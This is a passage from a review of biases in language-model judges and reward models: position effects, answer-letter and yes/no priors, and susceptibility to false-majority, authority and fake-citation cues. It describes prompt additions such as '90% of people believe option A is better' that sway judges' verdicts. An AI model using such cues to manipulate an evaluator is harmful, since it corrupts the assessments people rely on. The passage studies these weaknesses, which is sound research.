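Yin and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example. Suppose a model values option a at 5 and option b at 5.1, and whichever option comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. When a comes first, it scores 5.2 against 5.1, so the model chooses a. When b comes first, it scores 5.3 against 5, so the model chooses b. The model always chooses the first option, as it would if it had no preference between them.

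This is how a model behaves at temperature 0, where it almost always gives its most probable output. Higher temperatures add randomness. In the example, that randomness is a number drawn evenly from between −0.4 and 0.4 and added to the first option's value. When a comes first, it wins if the number is at least −0.1, with probability 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. When b comes first, it wins if the number is at least −0.3, with probability 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. Over equal numbers of both orders, b wins (0.375 + 0.875)/2, or 62.5%, of the comparisons. If the options were equally good, the first would win 75% of the time in either order, and each option would win half the comparisons, so b's higher share reveals a preference for b that the position bonus hid at temperature 0.

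The experiments with colours followed this pattern. At temperature 0, each model chose the same position at least 98% of the time at every level of quality. At temperature 1, the models had a statistically significant preference for one colour in eight of the twelve combinations of model and quality level. Yin and colleagues deliberately picked pairs in which neither colour won consistently, so the 98% figure is weak evidence about ordinary comparisons. The "better" colour was also only the one the model itself chose more often.

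In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took descriptions of experiments from published machine learning papers and made a copy of each with one serious flaw, usually by changing about 2% of the text. They therefore knew which version was better without relying on a judge. Judges saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the sounder design. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time, but right in both orders for only 43% of the pairs, so its verdict depended on the order in about 46% of them. This is probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers had removed pairs that some models found easy. But the best models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, still scored 8 or 9 points lower when they had to be right in both orders.

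If these judges were only breaking ties, the verdicts they got right in only one order should have been lucky guesses. Ebadian and colleagues had another model read the reasons given for those verdicts. Opus 4.6 had identified the planted flaw in 92% of them, and the much smaller Haiku 4.5 in 76%. The judges could see the flaw in one order, usually when the sound design came first, but chose the flawed design when the order changed. Position therefore distorted their judgement, at least on experts' questions of this kind. When the sound design came second, several judges also reasoned for longer and were less confident, even when they reached the right verdict.

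### How architecture and training could cause it

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In each layer of a transformer, every token takes in information from other tokens, and its "attention" is the weight it gives to each of them. A causal mask sets the weight of every later token to zero, so that the model can learn to predict text it hasn't seen yet. If answer A comes first, the judge therefore has no access to answer B while it processes A, but it has access to A while it processes B.

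A text of four tokens shows how this could favour early text. Suppose each token divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. In the first layer, token 4 takes a quarter of its information from each position. But token 1 receives all of its own attention, half of token 2's, a third of token 3's and a quarter of token 4's, which adds up to about 2.08, while token 4 receives only 0.25. In the next layer, tokens 2, 3 and 4 already carry information from token 1, so the same equal division makes token 1 the source of about 52% of the information in token 4. Token 4's own share falls to about 6%.

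Xinyi Wu and colleagues at MIT analysed this process mathematically. According to MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models*, they found that causal masking can favour the beginning of a text even when the training data don't, and that adding layers strengthens this bias. Positional encodings, which give the model each token's position, can counteract the bias by linking words more strongly to their neighbours, but this effect weakens as layers are added. The researchers also found that some position bias comes from the training data.

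Salvatore and colleagues tested how training contributes. They trained small models from scratch to recall lists of 64 items, using tasks from human memory research. Models that had to recall the whole list tended to start from its beginning, while those that had to recall only the last few items did best on the latest ones. When GPT-2 models learned both tasks together, their recall was worst in the middle, as it is in people. The whole-list task also produced primacy in an older type of network that reads from left to right, but not in T5, a transformer that reads its input in both directions. So having to remember every item equally produced primacy only in models that read in sequence.

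The human comparison was useful here because it suggested which tasks to try. But the experiment tested recall of lists, and a judge's prompt is arranged differently. It usually begins with instructions and a question, so any advantage for the very first tokens would go to those rather than to answer A. The verdict comes at the end, closer to answer B. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, estimated how much each word contributed to a model's next prediction, rather than how much attention it received. In four models, the influence of recent words grew from layer to layer, while that of early words was small and faded. The passages were only ten words long, and the last word matters a great deal for predicting the next. Even so, the results cast doubt on the assumption that whatever comes first has the most influence.

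The mask may matter more for judges because it stops the model from using later text when it processes earlier text. In *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026), models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions was over 14 percentage points higher when the relevant text came before the question and options than when it came after. With the text last, the models processed the options without access to it. A pairwise judge similarly reads the second answer in light of the first, but not the reverse. Ebadian and colleagues suspect a similar effect, in which reading the flawed design first distorts how a judge assesses the sound one. Such an effect could help or harm either answer, depending on the content of both.

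Attention isn't essential either. *Beyond Semantics* also found primacy and recency effects in state-space models, which read from left to right but pass information along in a running summary instead of using attention. Architecture explains well why order can affect a judge at all, but it can't yet predict which answer will benefit.

### Does reading in sequence make the bias inevitable?

People, like language models, take in speech and text in sequence, and Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) argue in *Bias by Necessity* that this is why the two share certain biases. On this view, a judge's position bias would resemble the human one because the same constraint produces both, not because the judge is taking a shortcut or has copied the bias from human text. The idea is attractive because it would explain why order effects appear in such different systems. Wu and colleagues support it with theorems and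 with experiments on people.

Their first theorem is that primacy bias is unavoidable if tokens attend at least somewhat to earlier tokens, a causal mask hides later ones, and the model's output depends on both content and position. But they define primacy bias as any difference between the output for a sequence and the output for its reverse, so a judge that always chose the last answer would count as having it. The theorem shows only that order changes the output for some input, which nearly follows from the third assumption alone.

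Wu and colleagues connect this result to primacy in the ordinary sense with a lemma that earlier positions always receive more total attention than later ones. This is true if attention is spread evenly, as in the four-token example, but not in general. Suppose there are three tokens, each of the first two attends almost entirely to itself, and the third attends almost entirely to the second. Then the second token receives about twice as much attention as the first, although all the lemma's assumptions hold. The proof overlooks that later tokens may attend more to recent ones. Recency is therefore a serious problem for the claim that primacy is inevitable, and it is common both in judges and in the people who rated guilt.

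The experiments on people concern anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate. In one, 289 participants estimated quantities such as the length of the Nile and saw a misleading number either before or after some background information. The number had more influence when it came first, with a reported effect size of d = 0.52 (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups). This falls within the range of 0.35 to 0.55 that Wu and colleagues predicted from their theory, but the averages and spreads they report imply a d of about 0.79, which is above that range. The prediction also depends little on the theory. Language models supply only a value of about 0.05 in the formula, which is then multiplied by a constant taken from earlier anchoring research. That constant has to lie between about 7 and 11 to give the predicted range.

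In the other experiment, 175 people made estimates while remembering either two digits or six. Remembering six increased the early number's advantage, and people with better working memory were less affected by its position. This is good evidence that limited memory contributes to the effect in people, but weaker evidence that it does so in a language model, which can attend to the whole prompt and doesn't have to hold one answer in mind while reading the other.

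A more modest version of the argument is still useful. A system that reads in sequence doesn't automatically ignore order, so its designers or users have to correct for its effect. Wu and colleagues calculate that removing the effect exactly by averaging over every possible order takes n! runs for n items, which is 3,628,800 for ten. A pairwise judge, though, has only two orders to average.

### What the causes imply for fixes

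The usual remedy is to show the judge each pair in both orders and accept a verdict only if it stays the same. This is useful because it works without knowing the cause or even the direction of the bias, both of which are very uncertain. A fixed correction would be riskier, because marking down the first answer to offset a bias found with strong answers could make verdicts on weak answers worse.

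How well swapping works depends on what the judge reports. Let q be the log-odds that the judge would give to answer 1 without any position effect, and suppose that coming first adds d to an answer's log-odds. Then:

log-odds of answer 1 when it comes first = q + d

log-odds of answer 1 when it comes second = q − d

Averaging the two orders gives q, so the position effect d cancels out. But if the judge returns only its preferred letter and d is larger than the size of q, it chooses the first answer in both orders, and the swap produces a tie. Yin and colleagues make the same objection to averaging, and add that randomising the order only randomises which option benefits. Randomising is still reasonable for a benchmark that averages thousands of comparisons, because the errors partly cancel. It doesn't help an individual job applicant, and in preference data it turns a systematic error into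 randomly scattered wrong labels.

A user who can see the judge's token probabilities can average the log-odds from both orders directly. Otherwise, Yin and colleagues recommend asking many times in both orders at a higher temperature, as in their example. A user would need about 120 verdicts to have an 80% chance of detecting that example's 62.5% preference for the better option. Averaging cancels the position effect only if it is the same size in both orders. If a judge overlooks a flaw only when the flawed design comes first, averaging will reduce the effect of the mistake but won't produce the comparison the judge should have made.

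Swapping also doubles the number of judging runs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) proposes checking a sample of the closest pairs first, since their verdicts are the most likely to change. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) investigates whether a judge's internal activations during one run can predict that swapping would change its verdict, which could make some second runs unnecessary. For longer lists, trying every order soon becomes impractical, but rotating the list so that each item appears once in each position takes only ten runs for ten items. *Hearing the Order* (2025) notes that averaging over rotations or all orders has consistently reduced position bias in multiple-choice tests. Rotation doesn't cover every combination of neighbours, though, so it may miss effects that depend on which answer the judge has just read.

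If position bias comes from the model's architecture, one remedy is to change how the model reads the answers. PINE (position-invariant inference) lets the answers attend to each other in both directions, then orders them by the model's attention values rather than their places in the prompt, so swapping them doesn't change the result. It needs no retraining but does need access to the model's internals, which rules it out for most commercial judges. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of judges, with and without PINE, for position bias and three other biases. When the judges debated, the biases increased sharply after the initial debate, and adding a judge that used PINE reduced them. PINE helped less when the judges didn't debate and a further model weighed up their verdicts.

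Telling the judge to ignore the order is much less promising, because the instruction changes neither the attention mask nor the order of the answers. Asking for more care has a similar limit. When Bessis and colleagues told GPT-4o to take its time and reason thoroughly about the criminal cases, the order of the evidence still affected its ratings, though somewhat less.

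## How much of a verdict comes from the answer word or label?

In a pairwise prompt, the first answer is usually labeled "A", so a judge that keeps choosing it may be reacting to the letter rather than the position. The verdict depends on which of a few tokens, such as "A" and "B" or "yes" and "no", is most probable, and some of these tokens are more probable than others whatever the answers contain. Someone who sees only the verdict can't distinguish the effect of this prior from an opinion about the answers.

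Suppose a judge favors the second answer, labeled "B", by 55 to 45 on content, but has a 60 to 40 prior for the letter "A". If these odds multiply, the odds of "A" against "B" are 0.60 × 0.45 to 0.40 × 0.55, or 0.27 to 0.22. The judge then picks "A" about 55% of the time at temperature 1, and every time at temperature 0, despite favoring the content of "B". After a swap, the favored answer has the letter "A" and wins about 65% of the time at temperature 1.

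Averaging a response's log-odds over both orders cancels the prior, just as it cancels a position effect, and recovers the preference of 55 to 45. Averaging the log-odds of "A" over the same two runs, +0.20 and +0.61, gives the prior: +0.41, or 60 to 40. In practice this figure also includes any position effect, because "A" comes first in both orders.

### Option letters and rating scales

The early evidence on such priors came from multiple-choice exams. Chujie Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. Llama-30B's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 68.2% when they moved every correct answer to option A, and fell to 41.2% when they moved them all to option D.

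To separate the effect of the letter from that of the position, the researchers shuffled the letters so that "B" could label any of the four options. In another version, they removed the letters. They measured how much GPT-3.5's accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. On one exam, the standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points with the usual letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with none, so most of the bias seems to have been toward letters rather than positions. Removing the letters also changed the task, since GPT-3.5 then had to write out the whole option. Shuffling is cleaner evidence, because the bias persisted even though each letter appeared in every position.

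These models are long out of date, but the results still bear on where a prior comes from. Llama models of different sizes had the same training data but leaned towards different letters, which is evidence against the idea that models simply copy a habit of exam writers, such as making C the right answer too often. When Chujie Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order and that it should consider them fairly, the variation rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1. Their correction, PriDe, estimates the prior by rotating the options on a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and divides it out of the probabilities for the rest. This takes little compute, but it relies on the prior staying much the same from one question to the next.

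*Look at the Text* (2024) objected that such tests considered only the probability of the first token, and argued that instruction-tuned models are more robust when judged by the answers they write. But Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing only the labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", altered models' moral judgments. They concluded that earlier findings about how closely models' morals match people's do not hold up.

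Label effects also appear in pairwise judging. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* describes tests by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, in which eight models chose "Response B" about 61% of the time, 11 points above an even split. Labels with no natural order, such as "ID_123", reduced this preference by 4 to 7 percentage points, which would be roughly a third to two thirds of the excess. Padolsey compares the result to human order and labelling effects, but the part that disappears when the labels change comes from the original labels. With "(A)" and "(B)" as labels, an instruction to avoid position bias increased the preference for the second option by more than 5 points.

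The rating scale made an even larger difference. For the same text, the average score for sexism was 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5 and 3.17 on a scale from A to E, where A meant highly sexist. Padolsey suspects that models have learned from sources such as star ratings that higher numbers are better, and so tend not to give high numbers for a bad quality. Letter grades could cause the opposite error, since an A usually means good. If so, both errors would come from human rating conventions rather than from a human bias about sexism.

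### A preference for "no"

"Yes" and "no" are answer tokens too, but a preference for one of them is harder to interpret because the words have meanings. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, reported that models giving moral advice showed omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting, which people also have. The models also preferred to answer "no", even after a rewording that reversed what "no" meant.

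*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the initial experiment compared four models with 285 Americans. The models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did, and only the models favoured answering "no". Cheung told 404 Media that the yes–no bias was surprising because research hasn't shown it in humans. The paper's title refers to amplified human biases, so it fits only one of the two main findings.

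Cheung and colleagues also compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, and the pretrained version had neither. Centaur, a version fine-tuned on records of human behavior in psychology experiments, also had neither, even though the omission bias looks human. So in this model at least, the biases came from the chatbot training or grew much stronger in it.

Omission bias and a preference for "no" can produce the same answers. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a friend could put a badly injured deer out of its misery. The first question asked whether to have the friend do it. The second said the friend was about to do it and asked whether to intervene. Answering "no" to both means doing nothing each time, though the deer lives in the first case and dies in the second. The paper counted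 this pattern as omission bias and found it in 55% of pairs for Gemma 3 12B, 49% for Llama 3.1 8B and 11% for Llama 3.1 70B.

Inaction was always the "no" answer, so a preference for "no" could look like a preference for inaction. A model that answered "no" at random 70% of the time, whatever the scenario, would answer "no" to both questions in 49% of pairs, "yes" to both in 9%, and consistently in 42%. Llama 3.1 8B's figures were 49%, 5% and 46%. Its answers probably did depend on the scenarios, but its omission score doesn't show that they did. A better test would include questions to which "yes" means inaction, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?"

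The rates also come from unusually difficult dilemmas. Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which a model playing five kinds of moral philosopher gave conflicting answers. The average rate of omission bias was about 30% on these scenarios, compared with 12% on a sample of those they left out.

### Separating the word from the verdict

In a yes/no question, a single token combines a verdict, a word and a position in the list of options. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) uses a set of questions designed to separate the three. The study tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 moral dilemmas, with different reasoning settings bringing the total to 23 configurations and 1.35 million trials. The main comparisons use 18 of the dilemmas because some models refused to answer two about a vet. The number of trials makes the measurements precise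 without making the dilemmas more varied.

The basic test asks whether the model approves of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposes it. The result amounts to

contrast = P("yes" to "approve") + P("yes" to "oppose") − 1

A model that gives opposite answers to the two questions scores zero, whatever its moral views. One that always answers "no" scores −1, and one that always answers "yes" scores +1. Huang also varied the order of the options in the prompt ("yes or no" versus "no or yes").

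Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking had the most extreme contrast, −0.908 with "yes" printed first. It almost always said "no", both to approving and to opposing. With "no" printed first, the contrast implied by Huang's published figures was −0.484. If the word and the position each contribute a fixed amount, then

word + position = −0.908

word − position = −0.484

Half the sum of the equations gives −0.696 for the word, and half their difference gives −0.212 for the position. The negative signs mean that the model favoured the word "no" and whichever option came last. The two effects reinforced each other when "no" was printed last and partly offset each other when it was printed first.

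This still doesn't show whether the model was biased towards the word "no" or towards rejection. To find out, Huang replaced the words with letters, as in "A for yes or B for no", and varied the verb, the meaning of the letters and their order in all eight combinations. A model biased towards rejection should have chosen whichever letter meant "no". Sonnet 4.5 had no clear preference for either verdict (+0.04), but it leaned towards the letter "B" by about 0.40, although only 11 dilemmas had enough usable answers for that estimate. Some usable answers to the yes/no questions were also missing for this model, so the effect sizes are less precise than they look.

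GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning turned off shows the reverse.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no thinking | GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast with "yes" printed first | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Part due to the answer word | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Part due to printed position | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Pull towards the affirmative verdict, with letters as answers | +0.04 | +0.42 |

Luna had the strongest bias towards the affirmative verdict in the study. It tended to choose whichever letter meant "yes", and did the same with numbers, plus and minus signs, Chinese words and the phrases "I do" and "I do not". But an audit that only compared "approve" with "oppose" would rank Luna as one of the least biased configurations and Sonnet 4.5 as the most biased.

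The audit misses this because "yes" is always both a word and the affirmative verdict, so the audit can measure only their combined effect. A bias towards the affirmative verdict would go unnoticed if a bias towards the word "no" cancelled it. That cancellation may not have happened with Luna, though, because Luna favoured "I do" over "I do not" when these phrases served as labels. The bias towards the affirmative verdict may instead arise only when the model has to translate its verdict into a code.

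The wording of the questions mattered too. "Oppose" isn't quite the opposite of "approve", since a person can do neither. Huang therefore retested three configurations with paired questions, one about each course of action. Luna's pull towards the affirmative verdict fell from 0.38–0.42 to 0.07–0.13 and was no longer distinguishable from zero, but Luna now leaned towards the word "no" (−0.29). Sonnet 4.5's lean towards "no" grew from −0.70 to −0.85.

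Neither a human-like bias nor a preference for certain tokens easily explains all these results. Sonnet 4.5's answers resembled a cautious person's reluctance to endorse drastic action, but the reluctance disappeared when a letter replaced "no". Luna's pull survived five sets of labels, so tokens don't explain everything. It looks more like the acquiescence that survey researchers find in people, but a general tendency to agree should also have survived the rewording, and most of the pull didn't. Huang avoids calling the pull acquiescence and gives each component a neutral name.

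### Close calls

The same lean can look large or small depending on how difficult the questions are. Huang had each model rate how acceptable the two courses of action were on numerical scales, which gave an estimate of its stance, θ, without any yes/no question. The probability of choosing one course then follows the formula

P = sigmoid((θ ± m) / s)

Here m is the strength of the pull, and s describes how gradually the model moves from one choice to the other as its stance changes. The sign is plus when the pull is toward that course and minus when it is toward the other.

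For example, if m and s are both 0.2, the pull makes a difference of 46 percentage points when the model has no preference (θ = 0), but only 4 points when θ is 0.8.

Huang found that, in the dilemmas, the effect was largest where a model was nearly undecided and vanished where its preference was strong. A bias of constant size is enough to produce this pattern, so the pattern isn't evidence of a human-like shortcut. A bias can also go unnoticed when the questions are easy. Gemini 3 Flash had small contrasts, but it was nearly undecided on only three of the dilemmas, and the fitted formula suggests that it had sizeable biases towards the word "no" and towards the first option, which worked against each other.

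Huang tested the formula by predicting how Claude Haiku 4.5 would respond to ten new dilemmas. The predicted average effect of the answer word was −0.44, and the actual effect was −0.49. But predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with a correlation of only 0.20, so the formula is more useful for describing a model's average behavior than for correcting a single verdict.

### Reasoning and free text

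More reasoning should reduce these biases if they are hasty shortcuts, and in some models it did. Sonnet 4.5's contrast shrank from −0.91 to −0.22 with a thinking budget. In Sonnet 4.6, the highest reasoning setting nearly eliminated the effect of position but left the lean towards "no" about as strong as before. GPT-5.4-mini's contrast rose from almost zero to +0.19 at low reasoning effort, then fell to +0.11 at high effort.

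As Luna's reasoning effort rose, its pull towards the affirmative verdict fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then to +0.22, although its contrast hardly changed. Requesting reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model does any. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of calls and Sonnet 5 in 99.1%, so comparing requested settings may not measure the effect of reasoning.

A more direct remedy is to avoid answer codes. Huang asked models to say in their own words what they would do, and had a separate model record which course of action they had chosen. When two models from different families did the recording, they agreed on 99.3% of the responses. In the remaining 159 cases, one recorded a choice and the other recorded none.

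That agreement shows that the decisions were easy to read, not that they were unbiased. Their median correlation of 0.87 with the models' numerical ratings is more reassuring. The decisions correlated equally well with the yes/no answers once Huang averaged over the opposing versions of each question. Someone who needs a yes/no format can therefore get an estimate close to the free-text one by balancing the questions in this way, though this takes more runs.

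Free text may work less well for a judge that compares two answers. A model facing a moral dilemma can name the action it would take, but a judge still has to refer to "the first response" or "Response B". Writing the verdict as a sentence also wouldn't change the order in which the judge processes the answers, or remove the effects its architecture produces from that order.

### When a reward model scores a single word

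A reward model outputs a number, so it has no prior for "A" or "yes" in its verdict. It can still favour particular tokens in the answers it scores. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies held about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. Of two reward models from the same developer, the one built on Gemma gave its highest score to "LOVE" and the one built on Llama gave its highest to "freedom".

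They also report that the reward models' sensitivity to framing mirrors human bias. When the question asked for the best thing, scores separated positive words more finely than negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, though only five of the ten models showed the reversal. They compare this with an experiment in which people considered two holidays, one with striking advantages and drawbacks and the other rather bland. People tended to choose the striking holiday both when asked which they preferred and when asked which they would cancel.

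The parallel between the holiday choices and the reward model's scores is weak. The people were inconsistent because they both preferred and rejected the same holiday. A reward model that distinguishes finely among terrible things when the prompt asks for the worst one is responding to the question. A closer parallel would be a word that scored highly as both the best and the worst thing. Christian and colleagues found only a small group of such words, including "depends" and "impossible", which are reasonable ways to avoid answering either question.

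Christian and colleagues also compare their results with the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after encountering them more often. Common words tended to score higher. After the researchers allowed for positive words being more common, the relationship remained statistically significant in eight of the ten models when the question asked for the worst thing, five when it asked for the greatest and only two when it asked for the best. But psychologists test mere exposure by varying how often people see something, and this experiment didn't vary the reward models' training. Common words may also just be better one-word answers than rare ones. The researchers suspect that the pretrained model's bias toward probable words carries over into the reward, which would explain the pattern without a mere-exposure effect.

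Something else seems to carry over from the underlying models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared the chat versions of Llama and Gemma without a separately trained reward model and found the same contrast. "Freedom" was the word that most distinguished Llama, and "Love" the one that most distinguished Gemma, at all three sizes of Gemma tested.

The lowest scores better show how naming a model's error after a human bias can mislead. In the Llama-based reward model, the word "homosexuals" ranked almost at the bottom, just above a fragment of programming code. In a person, such a ranking would suggest prejudice. Christian and colleagues think it more likely that words for minority groups appear disproportionately often in the unsafe answers that preference data mark as rejected, so the reward model learns to penalise the words themselves. The effect could be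 just as harmful to the people concerned, but correcting it requires preference data in which the same words also appear in good answers. Changing the labels or wording of a judging prompt would not provide that data.

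## Do judges defer to majorities and authorities as people do?

People conform when they change what they say or believe towards a group's view. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had given the same wrong answer aloud. People who answered alone almost never got it wrong, but those in the group repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time. They conformed much less often if one actor dissented or if they could write their answers privately. In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished informational influence, where people conform because others may know something, from normative influence, where they conform because standing out is unpleasant. Hard or ambiguous questions strengthen informational influence. Deference to experts also depends on the situation. In a 1981 experiment by Richard Petty,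 John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman, students who expected a proposed exam to affect them were influenced mainly by the arguments for it, while the source's expertise had more influence on students it would not affect.

An AI judge has no group in front of it and nothing obvious to lose by standing out, so the closer comparison is informational influence, where people treat others' opinions as evidence. If judges defer as people do, a claimed majority should sway them more when it is larger and when the answers are hard to tell apart, and an expert's name should sway them less when they examine the arguments.

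In 2024, Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues compared how human and model judges rated answers with fake references and rich formatting. Both features swayed both kinds of judge, according to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026). The biases matched only in direction, and for references they no longer match, because model judges released in 2026 mostly mark down answers with fake citations.

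### False majorities

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether reasoning protects a judge from such cues. They compared DeepSeek-R1 and a Llama model trained to reason in the same way with three models that answer directly. The judges chose between two answers in four sets of 100 preference pairs, and among ten options in four sets of 100 exam questions. The researchers then added a sentence supporting a wrong answer, such as "90% of people believe option A is better".

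R1's accuracy fell from 73% to 37% on the Emerton preference set and by 13 to 17 points on the other three preference sets. Llama 3.3 did worst, dropping from 75% to 19% on Emerton. On the exam questions, the five judges' average accuracy changed by at most 4 points in any subject.

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are no more robust to majorities than other models, but their figures slightly favor reasoning models. On preference sets, reasoning models lost fewer points than non-reasoning models from the same family in seven of eight comparisons. But GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, lost the least of all.

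Accuracy can't show that judges conform on matters of taste but not on matters of fact, because a judge that is already wrong can switch to the majority's wrong answer without lowering its accuracy. In chemistry, average accuracy was 50% both with and without the false claim, yet 41% of the answers changed. Some would have changed anyway, since the judges ran at a temperature of 0.7 and had ten options, and the study's robustness measure doesn't subtract these chance changes. Counting how often each judge switched to the answer named in the claim would have shown whether judges conform on matters of fact.

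Wang and colleagues also read what the two reasoning models wrote before their verdicts. They describe judges that start by assessing the answers independently, experience dissonance when they learn the majority view, and adjust their criteria until they agree with it, "mirroring human psychological responses to social influence". In their published example, the model compares two nearly identical answers about Captain Corelli's passion for music and romance. It writes that the facts are the same, then that the 90% majority suggests it has missed something, and then names a merit in the favoured answer.

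This looks like informational influence, because the model explicitly draws an inference from other people's opinions, but the two answers were almost tied, and a vote is a sensible way to break a tie. The stages in the example, such as "social influence" and "criteria shift", are labels the researchers attached to condensed excerpts. For the human comparison, they cite a book on critical theory and another on the accuracy of political experts, neither of which is a study of conformity. They also didn't vary the conditions that affect conformity in people, for instance by adding a dissenter.

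Their distraction test added an irrelevant sentence, such as "Answer B will go hiking this weekend". On Emerton, average accuracy fell from 75% to 57% when the sentence was about the right answer, and rose to 84% when it was about the wrong one. These judges tended to avoid the answer the sentence mentioned, whereas Vicuna in the CoBBLEr benchmark usually chose it. If the judges simply favoured whichever option the prompt named an extra time, the hiking sentence should have helped that option, as the majority claim did. Repeating the whole phrase "option A is better" could still explain part of the majority effect.

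### The same claims put to judges that write nothing

Lukassen and colleagues ran similar tests on typed decision models, a newer kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer in a single pass and generates no text. Most are language models fine-tuned for this purpose. The researchers compared eight of them with seven ordinary language-model judges, two from 2024 and five from 2026, using the prompts of the CALM benchmark. In the majority test, they told the judges that 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of people preferred the worse answer.

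They measured bias as

excess = share of verdicts that stay the same on a repeated prompt − share that stay the same with the cue

The decision model Jev changed 2% of its verdicts when it received the same prompt again and 22% when the prompt included a claim about the majority's view. Subtracting the first figure from the second leaves 20 points and corrects for chance changes, which Wang and colleagues did not remove.

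| Judges | Verdicts changed by the majority claim, per 100, beyond chance |
|---|---|
| Five decision models with a clear bias | 12 to 27 |
| The other three decision models | 3 to 7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 3 |
| Five language-model judges of 2026 | 1 to 6 |

None of the 2026 language-model judges met the study's standard for a bias, which required the whole 95% interval to lie above 5. The sharp drops Wang and colleagues measured are therefore a poor guide to current judges that write out their verdicts. Even a neutral note, saying only that one of the assistants was a software engineer, changed 2 to 5 verdicts in 100 among the decision models, so for the least affected of them, the majority claim had little more effect than any added note would.

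Two of the decision models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the ordinary judges. The claim changed 26% and 27% of their verdicts, but only 6% of Qwen's. All three share the same pretraining, so a tendency to conform learned from human text can't by itself explain the difference. Something about how the model is converted to a decision model, or how it is then used, must strengthen the effect. Lukassen and colleagues can't say whether the cause is the fine-tuning, the form of the request, the missing explanation or the way the verdict is read out.

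Judges may be more likely to follow a majority when they don't write an explanation, though writing one doesn't always prevent this. Writing gives a judge a chance to dismiss the claim that most people prefer an answer. In one published reply, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote that "popularity is not a measure of accuracy" and kept to the better answer. People also rely more on simple cues when they don't think an issue through. R1, however, wrote out its reasoning at length and still followed the majority.

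Some of the results match the conditions under which people defer more. A claimed majority of 90% swayed every decision model more than one of 60%. Across most of the tests, cues reversed 30% of the verdicts that a decision model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. As with answer words, though, a constant shift in the log-odds would also reverse mainly the close calls. And a larger majority is better evidence, so any judge that gave the claim some weight ought to respond more strongly to it.

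### Authorities

Wang and colleagues found that attaching an authority to the wrong answer raised the judges' average accuracy on Emerton, the preference task, from 66% to 74%, but lowered accuracy on the exam questions by 11 to 17 points, depending on the subject. They suggest that judges may check answers more thoroughly when they see a citation in the preference task, but are more inclined to believe an expert on difficult technical questions.

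Their published examples suggest another reason, though this is an inference they did not test. In the preference example, the authority is a fictitious book, "Principles of Information Verification", cited in brackets at the end of the answer. In the exam example, the prompt states that according to Professor Johnson, a renowned history expert at Harvard, a particular option is correct. The book citation is part of the answer and could make it look padded or dishonest, whereas the professor's claim is separate from the answer and identifies an option as correct. If these examples are typical, the comparison between preferences and facts also compares two different cues.

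Lukassen and colleagues' results support the first half of this reading. They had a model invent book references, web addresses and quotations, then added them to either the better or the worse answer. For the median decision model, accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. A closer look prompted by the citation should not have lowered accuracy, so the judges were marking down the answer that carried it.

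The 2026 language-model judges chose the cited answer 14 to 36 points less often when it was the worse answer and 32 to 39 points less often when it was the better one. GPT-4o, which took part in both studies, also chose it less often, by 13 or 14 points. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest judge, favoured cited answers. "Authority bias" has thus been used for opposite reactions in different generations of models, as "salience bias" was used for preferences for long and for short answers.

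Uncertainty made less difference here. Adding citations to the better answer overturned even verdicts that the decision models had given with confidence, so the judges weren't just using citations to break ties. It is less clear whether this is an error. One invented quotation has Nelson Mandela confirming, in a 1994 interview, that the last step in a bird's development is to leave the nest, and it seems reasonable to mark an answer down for that. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that only a test with real citations could show whether the judges penalize citations in general or only fabricated ones.

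### Notes attached to a single answer

A judge can also score one answer at a time, in which case a majority claim doesn't have to make it prefer one answer over another. *Inside the Unfair Judge* tested seven judges this way on 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks. The judges scored each answer from 1 to 10, with and without seven kinds of cue, most of which had a favourable and an unfavourable version. The table shows the average change in score for Llama-3.1-8B, one of the more susceptible judges, whose scores averaged 5.84 without cues.

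| What the cue concerned | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
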